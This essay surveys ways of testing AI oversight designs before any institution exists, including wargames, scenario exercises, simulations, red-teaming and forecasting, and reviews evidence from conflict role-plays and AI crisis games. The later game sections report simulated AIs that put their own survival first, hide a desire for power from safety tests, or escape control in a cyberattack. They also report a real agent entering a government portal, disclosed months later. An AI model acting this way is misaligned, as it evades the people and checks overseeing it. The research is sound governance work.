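# Methods for testing AI governance designs before any institution exists

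## What is being tested, and what would count as a correct prediction?

An AI oversight body is an organisation with a legal or agreed duty to watch, inspect, license or sanction the developers or users of artificial intelligence. Few such bodies have operated for long. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). New York State has created an office for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, within its Department of Financial Services, and the office got its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office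 gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Australia has so far only announced its regulator, which will enforce standards on independent evaluation, security and incident notification (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). The government has yet to detail the penalties (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

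At the Australian stage, the body exists only as a design, a written plan for its powers, staff, deadlines and penalties, and for the triggers that oblige it or a company to act. Legislators have to judge the design then, before the body has a record, because much of it is hard to change afterwards. For example, the Commission wants 38 more people for the AI Office, but the request must first pass through the EU's 2027 budget procedure, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Soares also quotes Chloé Touzet of the organisation SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

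*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) says that no major AI governance framework includes a systematic simulation of its own effects, and calls the result an "uncontrolled experiment". ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), a conference session description, claims that the only method for testing such frameworks is the one the session's organisers have built. At least five candidate methods exist, though this doesn't mean that any of them works.

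### An invented inspectorate

The methods are easier to compare when they all test the same design. Suppose a mid-sized country plans a national AI inspectorate with 40 staff to oversee ten developers. A developer needs a licence to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. It must report a serious incident within 72 hours, and the inspectorate can fine it up to $500 million.

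New York's office is the closest real match. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. New York requires no licence, though, and its fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations, so the invented maximum is far harsher. The difference from the EU's maximum is smaller, since 3 percent of turnover exceeds $500 million for any company with annual sales above roughly $16.7 billion.

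The invented inspectorate has forty people for ten developers, or four each, including managers and lawyers. That is a small staff, but not absurdly small compared with the EU's AI Office. A Commission official told Soares that the office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

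### The five methods

A wargame is an exercise in which people play opposing roles and each side's moves change what the others face. For the inspectorate, one team might play the inspectors and others the developers, one of which tries to hide an unlicensed training run. Someone then has to rule on whether the inspectors find it, and it matters a lot who makes this ruling, which is called adjudication. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, separates games in which fixed rules and results tables decide outcomes from games in which umpires do. Umpires sometimes start with a situation the organisers need and choose rulings that lead to it. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, also does not count an event as a wargame if it yields only what the participants said.

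Scenario exercises come in two forms. A scenario is a written, step-by-step account of one possible future, and designers use it to check whether a plan would work in that future. In a tabletop exercise, officials or stand-ins meet with a facilitator to discuss how they would respond to an invented crisis as it unfolds. A tabletop exercise may have opposing sides, but US emergency planners usually put competitive games in a separate category, as the California Hospital Association's *What difference between tabletop exercise drill functional exercise and full scale exercise* does. The inspectorate's planners might start with a developer that telephones on a Friday night about a model it can no longer control, and ask who has the authority to order a shutdown.

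An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many separate actors follow rules or make choices, and their interactions produce the overall result. The modeller might have each developer conceal an incident whenever *p* × *F* is smaller than *C*, where *p* is the chance of discovery, *F* the fine and *C* the cost of reporting. With a $500 million fine and a 10 percent chance of discovery, a developer would conceal any incident that cost more than $50 million to report. The modeller then runs the program many times with different staff numbers. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) states that such models are useful for exposing unintended consequences, not for prediction. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* goes further and treats how firms will restructure to escape a "high-risk" label as a question that simulation can answer. Such predictions are difficult because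 nobody can measure *p* for a body that has never inspected anyone.

Red-teaming a draft rule means reading it as an opponent would, to find ways to avoid it or make it useless. A red team might notice that a developer could split one training run into two that each fall below the licence threshold, or could put off "determining" that an incident has happened so that the 72 hours never begin. The practice comes from military war games and was later taken up in cybersecurity. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises AI companies for applying it only to things they have already built, when it was originally meant for criticising things in advance. A related but less adversarial method is the trial application, also called policy prototyping, in which the firms or officials that a draft rule would bind apply it to real cases before it becomes law.

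In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for stated events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. They usually use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming something else happens, such as the chance of a major unreported incident by 2030 if the country sets up the inspectorate.

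### Finding flaws, rehearsing people, predicting performance

Organisers use these methods for three purposes, which official guidance tends to group together. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, says a tabletop exercise can raise awareness, validate plans and rehearse concepts. The State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types* likewise combines testing plans, finding gaps and familiarising staff with their roles. A single afternoon's exercise may well serve all of these purposes, but success at one is no evidence of success at another, and each requires quite different proof.

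Showing that a design has a flaw requires the least evidence. If a red team shows that splitting a training run defeats the licence threshold, the drafters can check the claim against their text, and one sound example is enough. Rubel describes a military game which revealed that none of the US services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. That finding was useful whether or not the rest of the game resembled a real war. It is much harder to learn how many flaws a method misses. One could plant known defects in a draft and count how many the team finds. A short list of findings alone doesn't certify a design. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), which proposes red teams for company boards, states that a finding shows the conditions under which assumptions may fail, but doesn't establish safety or compliance.

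Rehearsal is meant to prepare the people who take part. In another of Rubel's examples, a state emergency agency learned from a game that it had to request federal help formally in a disaster and could not just wait for it to arrive. To show that a rehearsal worked, one would compare participants with similar people who did not take part, and see who acted faster or made fewer mistakes in a later emergency or an unannounced drill. Participants' satisfaction with the rehearsal is weak evidence that it worked. An institution that does not exist yet has no staff, so stand-ins do the learning, and they may never work there.

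Prediction is the most demanding aim. It requires statements, made before their makers know the outcome, that prove right more often than some simple alternative would. Many practitioners do not claim to predict. *Why Model?* (Epstein 2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. Rubel holds that a war game can never be truly predictive and that its results are at best "indicative", pointing to possibilities and to potential links between cause and effect. Yet he also grants that valid knowledge is predictive to the extent that it lets a decision-maker do better than chance. A minister who chooses 80 inspectors over 40 because of a game has used it as a forecast, even if its organisers did not call it one.

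*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) shows how easily the purposes of testing can be confused. It proposes a warning system for frontier AI modelled on bank supervision, and its validation plan centres on exercises between attacking and defending teams. It assumes that the major laboratories will comply with the rules and leaves non-compliance for later work. Exercises based on that assumption could improve the system's procedures a good deal, but they could not provide an estimate of how much cheating it would catch.

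### What performance means

A prediction that the inspectorate will "work" is too vague to be proved wrong, so a tester has to choose something to count. Six measures cover most of what people want from an oversight body.

The most obvious outcome to predict is the share of violations detected. If developers break the rules 20 times and the inspectorate finds 12 cases, it has detected 60 percent. The total is hard to know because hidden violations don't appear in the inspectorate's files, but random audits or later whistleblowers can provide an estimate. According to ABC News, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-statistics portal on 18 June 2026 and the company told the government in September, so a count in August would have missed the incident.

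Detection has to be weighed against false alarms. Suppose the inspectorate checks 1,000 cases a year, ten of which are real violations, and its checks catch 90 percent of violations but wrongly flag 5 percent of everything else. It will raise nine true alarms and about fifty false ones. Forty staff could spend most of their year on innocent cases despite the 90 percent detection rate.

Speed of response is easier to measure, though it can mean the time from incident to report, from report to first order, or from order to remedy. Statutory deadlines, such as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, are a poor guide to any of these intervals. An average over reported incidents leaves out the slowest cases, which are the ones nobody reported.

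Assessing independence from the regulated firms takes more judgement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's largest developers must pay a proportionate share of the oversight office's running costs. The levy shields the office from state budget cuts, but it also gives the firms a reason to keep the office small. Better signs of independence might be how often senior officials overrule their inspectors after a firm complains, or how many inspectors leave for jobs with the firms they inspected.

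Another test is whether an institution survives political change. A presidential order directs US federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and New York's is a likely target. The AI Office is under pressure from the same administration. Soares reports that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". One can check after an election whether a body still has its powers and budget, but it may have kept them by doing very little.

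The final effect on harm matters most, but it is the hardest to observe because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the institution. When disasters are rare, even the record of what happened is weak evidence of whether the institution works. New York's law defines catastrophic risk by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If the yearly chance of such an incident were 5 percent, a country with no inspectorate would still have a 77 percent chance of going five years without one.

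### Predictive validity and the shortage of cases

Predictive validity is the degree to which a method's results match what later happens. A single exercise, however impressive, cannot establish it, because it describes how the method performs over many uses. Rubel points out that wargaming has no accepted criteria for telling a sound game from a flawed one, and that most games are played only once. Different players might have made different choices in the same game.

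Before anyone can score a prediction, it needs a measure, a number, a period and an arbiter, and it must be possible for it to turn out false. An example is "In the inspectorate's first two years, developers will report at least 80 percent of serious incidents within 72 hours, as judged by an independent audit in year three."

Waiting until year three is slow, so researchers can instead backtest the method by applying it to a past case, using only what was known beforehand, and comparing its answer with the record. For example, they could take a regulator founded decades ago, run the game or model using only documents that existed the day before the regulator opened, and write down the result before looking at the history. It is hard to keep knowledge of the outcome out of the test. Players may already know what happened, and a modeller may adjust the model until it reproduces the known outcome,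 which does not show that the model can predict.

Even an honest backtest is limited by a shortage of cases. Suppose a method predicts whether each of eight institutions met its targets, and gets six right. Eight coin flips have 256 equally likely outcomes, of which 37 give six or more correct calls (28 give six, eight give seven and one gives eight), so a coin would do as well or better about 14 percent of the time. If five methods that were no better than a coin each had such a trial, the chance that at least one of them scored six or more would be about 54 percent.

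A stricter threshold also rejects good methods. Coin-flipping would get seven or more of eight cases right only 3.5 percent of the time, but a method that is right in three cases out of four would fall short of seven 63 percent of the time. Eight cases are therefore too few to separate good methods from lucky ones. With 40 cases, coin-flipping would match that method's success rate, with 30 or more correct, in only about one in 900 such tests.

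Random guessing may be too easy a baseline to beat. If three-quarters of new institutions miss their targets, someone who always predicts failure has a 68 percent chance of being right about at least six of eight, without studying any of them. The cases are also not fully independent. The EU and New York oversee many of the same companies and face the same US federal government, so a single political decision could cause both to fail and be counted as two results.

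AI bodies can add little to the sample yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November 2026, less than four months after the AI Office's powers began, that the Commission had put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. New York offers a cleaner opportunity, because a forecaster can still commit to a prediction before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From the start of 2028, the department must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. Those reports could settle a forecast of the number reviewed, but not of how many incidents developers did not disclose.

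## Do wargames predict what people in a conflict decide?

A wargame begins with a scenario that all the players accept. The scenario doesn't have to involve war (Tecott 2022, *Article Review 157*), so a wargame can be about a dispute between a regulator and a company.

For the invented inspectorate, the scenario might be that a developer has trained a large model without a licence and a newspaper has found out. Each player receives a role sheet that the others don't see. The chief inspector learns that parliament will vote on the inspectorate's budget in three months. The developer's chief executive learns that a competitor will release a similar model in six weeks. The minister has privately promised investors a year without fines. These private aims give the players reasons to bluff, stall and make deals, which people discussing the same case around a table don't have.

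Wargames proceed in turns. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024) describes how the Pentagon's political games of the 1960s worked. Each team read the scenario and sent messages stating its military and political moves. A control team of experts then judged the results of those moves, updated the scenario and asked for another round. A game usually simulated two to four months of events and ended with a debrief, where all the participants discussed the result. Rubel advises analysts to trace outcomes back to the players' decisions and umpires' rulings, because events in an invented world mean nothing by themselves.

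Some games need no umpire because the players' own decision is the forecast. For example, the players can decide whether the developer accepts a fine or goes to court. Researchers have compared small, inexpensive games of this kind with what happened in real disputes.

### Students, game theorists and eight real conflicts

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested role-playing against expert analysis on six real conflicts. In one, Dutch artists were protesting over government financial support. In another, an appliance maker wanted to sell its goods through supermarkets. American football players and team owners disagreed about how to divide the league's revenue. Managers at British Steel disagreed about whether to buy expensive new plant. Nurses had gone on strike over pay, and the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about a product called Panalba.

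Participants received a neutral description of each conflict and a list of decisions the parties might have reached. The descriptions disguised most of the names (British Steel became "Zenith"), and participants had to say if they recognised the case. Green excluded the answer of a game theorist who recognised the artists' protest. He kept a group in which one student recognised Zenith, because she did not remember what the company had decided.

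In the role-plays, each player read one role and had to stay in it throughout. The nurses' dispute had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, whom the two sides had to accept if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. In Zenith, ten players formed a single committee. Groups typically had 30 to 60 minutes, then picked the option on the list that matched their decision. Groups that ran out of time picked the option they thought they would have reached.

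Other participants, mostly students, read the same material and chose the most likely decision without role-playing. Green also wrote to 558 specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, and 21 sent forecasts. The role-plays were right 64 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent and the unaided judges 28 percent. Picking at random from the lists would have been right 27 percent of the time. The 158 role-plays involved 933 people, but 119 of the role-plays came from earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School and his colleagues.

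Commentators suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theory better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three cases of types that game theorists had tried to predict: a pay grievance at a New Zealand students' association, the telephone company Alltel's 2001 bid for its rival CenturyTel, and a 1975 confrontation in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates. Green dropped Panalba, which left eight conflicts. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

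| Conflict | Random pick | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Supermarket sales | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates dam | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
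| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners beforehand how accurate each method would be, the median guess was higher for game theorists (50 percent) than for role-players (40 percent).

A single role-play was still wrong 38 percent of the time. When Green ran each conflict at least ten times and took the most common outcome, it was right in seven of the eight cases, compared with three of eight for the game theorists. Picking at random would get seven or more right less than once in a thousand tries. Most organisers play their game only once, so they should expect an error rate closer to 38 percent, if Green's results apply to their games at all.

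Armstrong attributes the better forecasts of students pretending to be steel executives, compared with experts, to the realism of the method. He argues that accuracy rises with realism, and a role-play includes the haggling and emotion that analysts leave out. Green cites an earlier experiment in which giving the role descriptions to unaided judges did not improve their forecasts, so the extra reading probably isn't the reason. The experiments don't show which part of the interaction matters.

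These results are also weak evidence about game theory itself. The game theorists spent about 40 minutes on each case, and nothing suggests that they built formal models. Five economics students rated the theorists' explanations, on average, 2.2 out of 10 for applying game theory. The study measured how well such experts judge a dispute they have just read about. Neither more experience nor more time made them more accurate.

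### How far to trust these results

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued for leaving out Panalba because its players all sat on one board, with nobody representing the consumers. Panalba was also the only conflict in which the game theorists did better than the role-players, by 84 percent to 76. Armstrong had proposed the principle earlier but applied it after seeing the results, so the exclusion deserves some suspicion. Without Panalba, the role-players' average falls only from 64 to 61 percent, while the game theorists' falls from 37 to 28, which is no better than chance. Armstrong then removed each of the other five conflicts in turn, and the role-players' average stayed between 56 and 69 percent.

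Armstrong thought the design favoured the game theorists, because they had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names, while many of the students were simply in class that day. But Armstrong was not neutral, since much of the data was his and he had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green answered the reviewers' substantive concerns reasonably. Still, he asked for a replication by someone who believed in game theory. The 2005 study doesn't meet that request, because it is Green's follow-up, and at that time Green could find no comparisons of these methods except his own and Armstrong's.

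Eight conflicts is a small sample, and nobody can show that they are typical. The forecasters had only three to six options to choose from, and in six of the eight cases the researchers drew up the list after the dispute had ended, which made it easy to include the right answer. Knowing the outcome may also have influenced which facts they included in the descriptions. Everyone worked from the same material, so this doesn't easily explain the gap between the methods, but it could make all of them look more accurate than they would be on a live dispute. Green also asked five people to compare the options with what had happened, and in three conflicts most of them thought that no option matched fully, so the scoring was not clear-cut.

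Using students as players may be less of a problem than it seems. Green ran the nurses' dispute with two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, but both then named the correct outcome. Two groups are too few to show whether experience helps.

A role-play can also be useful when its most common result is wrong. Armstrong describes royalty talks between a forecasting institute and its publisher. Role-playing put the chance of a cancelled contract at 42 percent, while unaided judgement put it at 12 percent. The contract was cancelled, and anyone who had treated the 42 percent as a warning could have prepared for it.

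### The games about bombing North Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran Sigma, a series of games on Southeast Asia whose players included some of the country's most senior officials. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, the game of April 1964 lasted four days and had three teams of about 15 players. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong guerrillas, and the third China. Umpires decided the outcomes without a fixed set of rules.

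The American teams repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) found the same result across different scenarios, rules and players. In a second game late that summer, General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam, which answered the bombing by sending more troops south. The game ended with the bombing still under way and South Vietnam in a worse state than ever, according to Robert Johnson, the State Department official in charge, whose account is reported in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985).

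Some details of the games closely matched later events. According to the Hoover Institution, the games had a major bombing campaign starting in early spring 1965, and the real one began on 2 March. In the games, US Marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February, ten days before the actual landing. The games also included more than 500,000 American troops in Vietnam and mass protests in the United States, both of which happened.

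The games did change some players' minds. CIA director John McCone and the diplomat George Ball lost confidence in bombing, and Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air strikes that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. Others rejected the result. Some, including Air Force chief Curtis LeMay, thought the games were biased, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara complained that they put human emotion above rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the findings got past McNamara to President Johnson, although Robert Johnson believed that the president had probably read them. Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big* also describes policymakers ignoring war games that didn't support their plans.

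Bias against unwelcome news is only part of the explanation. Robert Johnson said that officials felt they had no alternative, and his own committee couldn't suggest a strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. The games may also have helped the president put off the choice. William Bundy, another senior official, later called the planning of spring 1964 an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed for action before the election. The 1965 game could hardly have affected the decision, because it began on 26 July and the president announced on 28 July that he was sending more troops.

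The Sigma series is weaker evidence than Green's experiments that wargames predict decisions. Nobody decided in advance which statements would count as forecasts, and a list of correct forecasts doesn't give an accuracy rate without a count of the wrong ones. The players included officials who were planning the war, which may explain why some dates in the games were nearly right.

A more serious problem is that the main finding depended on the umpires, who decided whether North Vietnam could withstand the bombing. According to Jacquelyn Schneider, who moderated the Hoover Institution's discussion, several people on the North Vietnamese team had commissioned or heard briefings on a study by the think tank RAND that found the Viet Cong highly motivated, and this also influenced the umpires. The game's answer was therefore partly an expert opinion that its organisers had put in. That opinion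 was correct, but replaying the game with the same umpires could not settle LeMay's complaint that they gave air power too little weight. The historian Mark Moyar adds that the games mostly tested gradually increasing pressure, so they provide little evidence about the heavy early bombing that the military chiefs wanted.

### Are games evidence?

Admiral Chester Nimitz said that nothing in the Pacific war had surprised the US Navy except the kamikaze attacks, because officers had played it all out beforehand at the Naval War College. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, compared the College's 1936 rules and scenarios with the war, and they did not match. The games centred on a decisive daytime battle between big-gun ships, gave aircraft a minor role and left out convoys. Curry accepts that officers may still have learned a lot from playing.

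Curry also looked up how four declassified or published Cold War games treated the same event, a Soviet T-62 tank firing at a stationary British tank 750 metres away. The chance of destroying it ranged from 6 percent in one set of rules to 96 percent in another. The games he examined also left out a supply problem that may have mattered more. By his calculation, Soviet divisions had so few trucks until the mid-1970s that an invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days. Curry still thinks games are invaluable for training, but he does not think their value depends on accurate forecasts.

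The inspectorate's game would have the same weakness wherever the umpires have to choose a number. The inspectorate will look effective if the umpires give inspectors a 60 percent chance of finding an unlicensed training run, and useless if they set the chance at 6 percent.

Defenders of games put more weight on the players than on such numbers. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, argue that behaviour in a game resembles real behaviour more closely than survey answers do, because players are immersed in the situation, deal with other people and face the results of their own choices. Experienced officials can also take part. Yet Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction. Tecott finds this inconsistent, I think rightly, because a game that reveals what causes people to act in a certain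 way should also improve forecasts of how they will act.

 

Tecott doubts that a minister under real pressure would choose the same way as a player, who suffers no real loss when a city falls in the game. Rubel observes that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in life, partly because they don't have to live with the results after the game ends. For example, someone playing a chief inspector in a two-day game can fine a developer the full $500 million without having to work with its lawyers for the next ten years.

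Organisers can distort a game through its pace as well as through the umpires' rulings. In a Naval War College game in 2000 that Rubel describes, a small group of experts played the national leadership. The game's directors pressed them to decide quickly, the commanders below them won an overwhelming victory, and the organisers concluded that fast command was highly beneficial. Real leaders might have taken much longer, so the conclusion was invalid. An inspectorate's game would have the same flaw if the minister approved every shutdown order within minutes.

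### Playing the same game many times

Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, share many of these criticisms and object that there is nothing to compare a single run's result with. They propose treating the game as an experiment, in which organisers randomly assign players to two versions that differ in one respect, run each version repeatedly, and publish the rules so that other teams can repeat the work.

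SIGNAL is a game built to test whether low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Organisers could give these weapons to players in some games and withhold them in others. The results gave some support to the view that the weapons make nuclear use more likely, and players used them in place of larger ones. Random assignment makes it more credible that the weapons caused the difference, but it does not make the players' fear of nuclear war any more real. There is also almost no record of real nuclear use to check the result against.

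For the inspectorate, organisers could set the maximum fine at $500 million for half the groups and $50 million for the other half, then count how often a developer hides an incident. Detecting an effect could take many games. Suppose developers hide the incident in three of ten games with the large fine and six of ten with the small one. If the fine made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about 18 percent of the time. With 15 of 50 against 30 of 50, that probability would be well below 1 percent. That result would show that the larger fine deters these players in this game, but the rate of concealment among real developers could be far from either 30 or 60 percent.

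### A single decision or years of enforcement

Part of an oversight body's work is quite similar to Green's conflicts. When the inspectorate threatens its first large fine, the developer can pay, bargain, go to court or withdraw its model from the country. There are few parties, their interests are fairly clear, and the outcome depends mainly on what they decide. The inspectorate's designers could list the possible outcomes in advance and have ten groups play the case. Green estimated that writing a description and running ten role-plays would take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time. If eight of the ten groups ended in a small settlement, the designers would have reason to doubt that the statutory maximum will deter developers. However, none of Green's eight conflicts involved a regulator enforcing a law, so his 62 percent is only a rough guide to how often such a game would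 predict the outcome correctly.

Routine enforcement is much harder to simulate in a wargame. Over three years, forty inspectors would make thousands of small choices about which files to open and which explanations to believe. Some inspectors would quit, and developers would learn what the others overlook. All of this would affect the share of violations detected, and an umpire would have to invent most of it.

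One case suggests that role-playing can sometimes also forecast how firms will behave under new rules. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its state electricity generator, and a rival company, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the firms in the new market. The role-players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the company ignored the result. One of its managers later told Green that the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". Firms in that market traded repeatedly under new rules, which is closer to life under a regulator than a strike or a takeover is. But the evidence is one manager's recollection, and Green gives no figures. A designer can reasonably use games to forecast how a few parties will settle the inspectorate's first big case, but not how many violations the inspectorate will catch in its third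 year.

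## What have wargames shown about proposed AI oversight?

In the best-known AI games, ministers and company executives race to build advanced AI or face a crisis that an AI system has caused. The designers did not set out to test an oversight body, and oversight comes up when the players try to create it or discover that they lack it. The games are therefore more informative about the conditions an inspectorate would face than about any particular design for one.

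### Races and broken agreements

The game Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total. At least four teams, usually of two or three people each, represent the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

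Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to its moves without knowing the others' moves. A team may take only two policy actions per turn, but these can be anything its players think of. It also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree" with four levels, and it can keep any of its actions or research secret. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, using judgement, dice and the teams' scores for diplomatic, military and cyber power. At the top level of the tree, a team can deploy AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Another dice roll determines whether that system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

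The companies nearly always raced each other when their research was public. They spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, but left their own safety work until the end or tried to get governments to share the cost. No team that could deploy the most advanced AI held it back over safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

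Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale. Sometimes a government team took strong safety measures early and then turned to other goals, which is a reason to doubt that the inspectorate would keep its budget through its fifth year.

International agreements rarely held. In the few games where the parties agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each one whether it would comply. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little work into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated.

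Weak security also led to thefts of research secrets and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. These thefts were among the most common events in the games, and one on the last turn could give the leader's technology to its rival. The inspectorate's licence conditions would bind the developer that trained a model but not a foreign government that stole it. Players rarely prioritised audits of AI laboratories, the closest thing in the game to the inspectorate's work.

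Some of these patterns follow from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so slow government is partly an assumption of the game. When the American team tried to nationalise a company, facilitators required extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress and the courts, which made nationalisation harder in the United States than in China. The game's ending may also encourage racing, because a team that deploys a dangerous system on the final turn has little time left to face the consequences.

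The broken agreements are better evidence, since each team chose for itself whether to cheat. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe events as happening "often" or "usually" instead of counting them. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

The three facilitators acknowledge other limits. They helped design the game, ran it and wrote the article. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent. They also left out games with a "policy tree", a feature they introduced in 2023 to reflect research on governing advanced AI. Those games would probably be more useful to the inspectorate's designers than the 43 they analysed.

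### When one government is more cautious

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, runs a similar exercise. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon session with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another played his chief of staff, and one man represented everybody working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace AI 2027 forecast.

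Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. His roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Other rolls can produce an AI with good or mixed values. Using dice stops the organisers from deciding before each game that the AI is hostile, though they still choose the odds.

The organisers have also varied how worried and competent the governments are. In "Plan A", the American leadership is much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expect the real one to be. It leads an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the worried and competent one, and everyone else behaves as the players expect. One person who played both versions saw the humans win easily in "Plan A" and the AIs win easily in "Optimal China".

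That player attributed this to bargaining power. The United States had far more computing power and could expect to win a race, so in Plan A China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China could not persuade even Brazil to back a counterproposal. In the other game, China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not fear losing control of AI. A mid-sized country would have even less bargaining power, so its inspectorate would be unlikely to slow the leading developers abroad.

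Two games are not enough to establish this. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought that China could have played more aggressively, and the game started only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left China little time. Between the versions, the American government also became less cautious while the Chinese government became more cautious. A game in which both were cautious would help to separate the two effects.

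In the second game, the American laboratories' safety tests missed the AI's desire for power because they mostly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI avoided anyway. The inspectorate would have licensed this model if passing such tests were the condition for a licence.

### What officials lacked in a crisis

The think tank RAND runs shorter exercises on a much larger scale. Girven, who works on them, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Many people define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. Girven describes the aim of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness".

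A typical exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play a committee that advises the US president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario has two turns. The second is fixed in advance, whatever the committee recommends in the first, so these are tabletop exercises rather than wargames.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a wargame, each with different players. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

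The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was an AI, they wanted China's help at once to shut down networks, which they could hardly seek while treating China as an attacker. They also wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines, but did not know which ones these were or whether the government could switch them off. Much of the information they needed belonged to the companies that owned the affected networks.

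The same problem came up in a scenario without an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. The players had to judge whether such claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to check them quickly.

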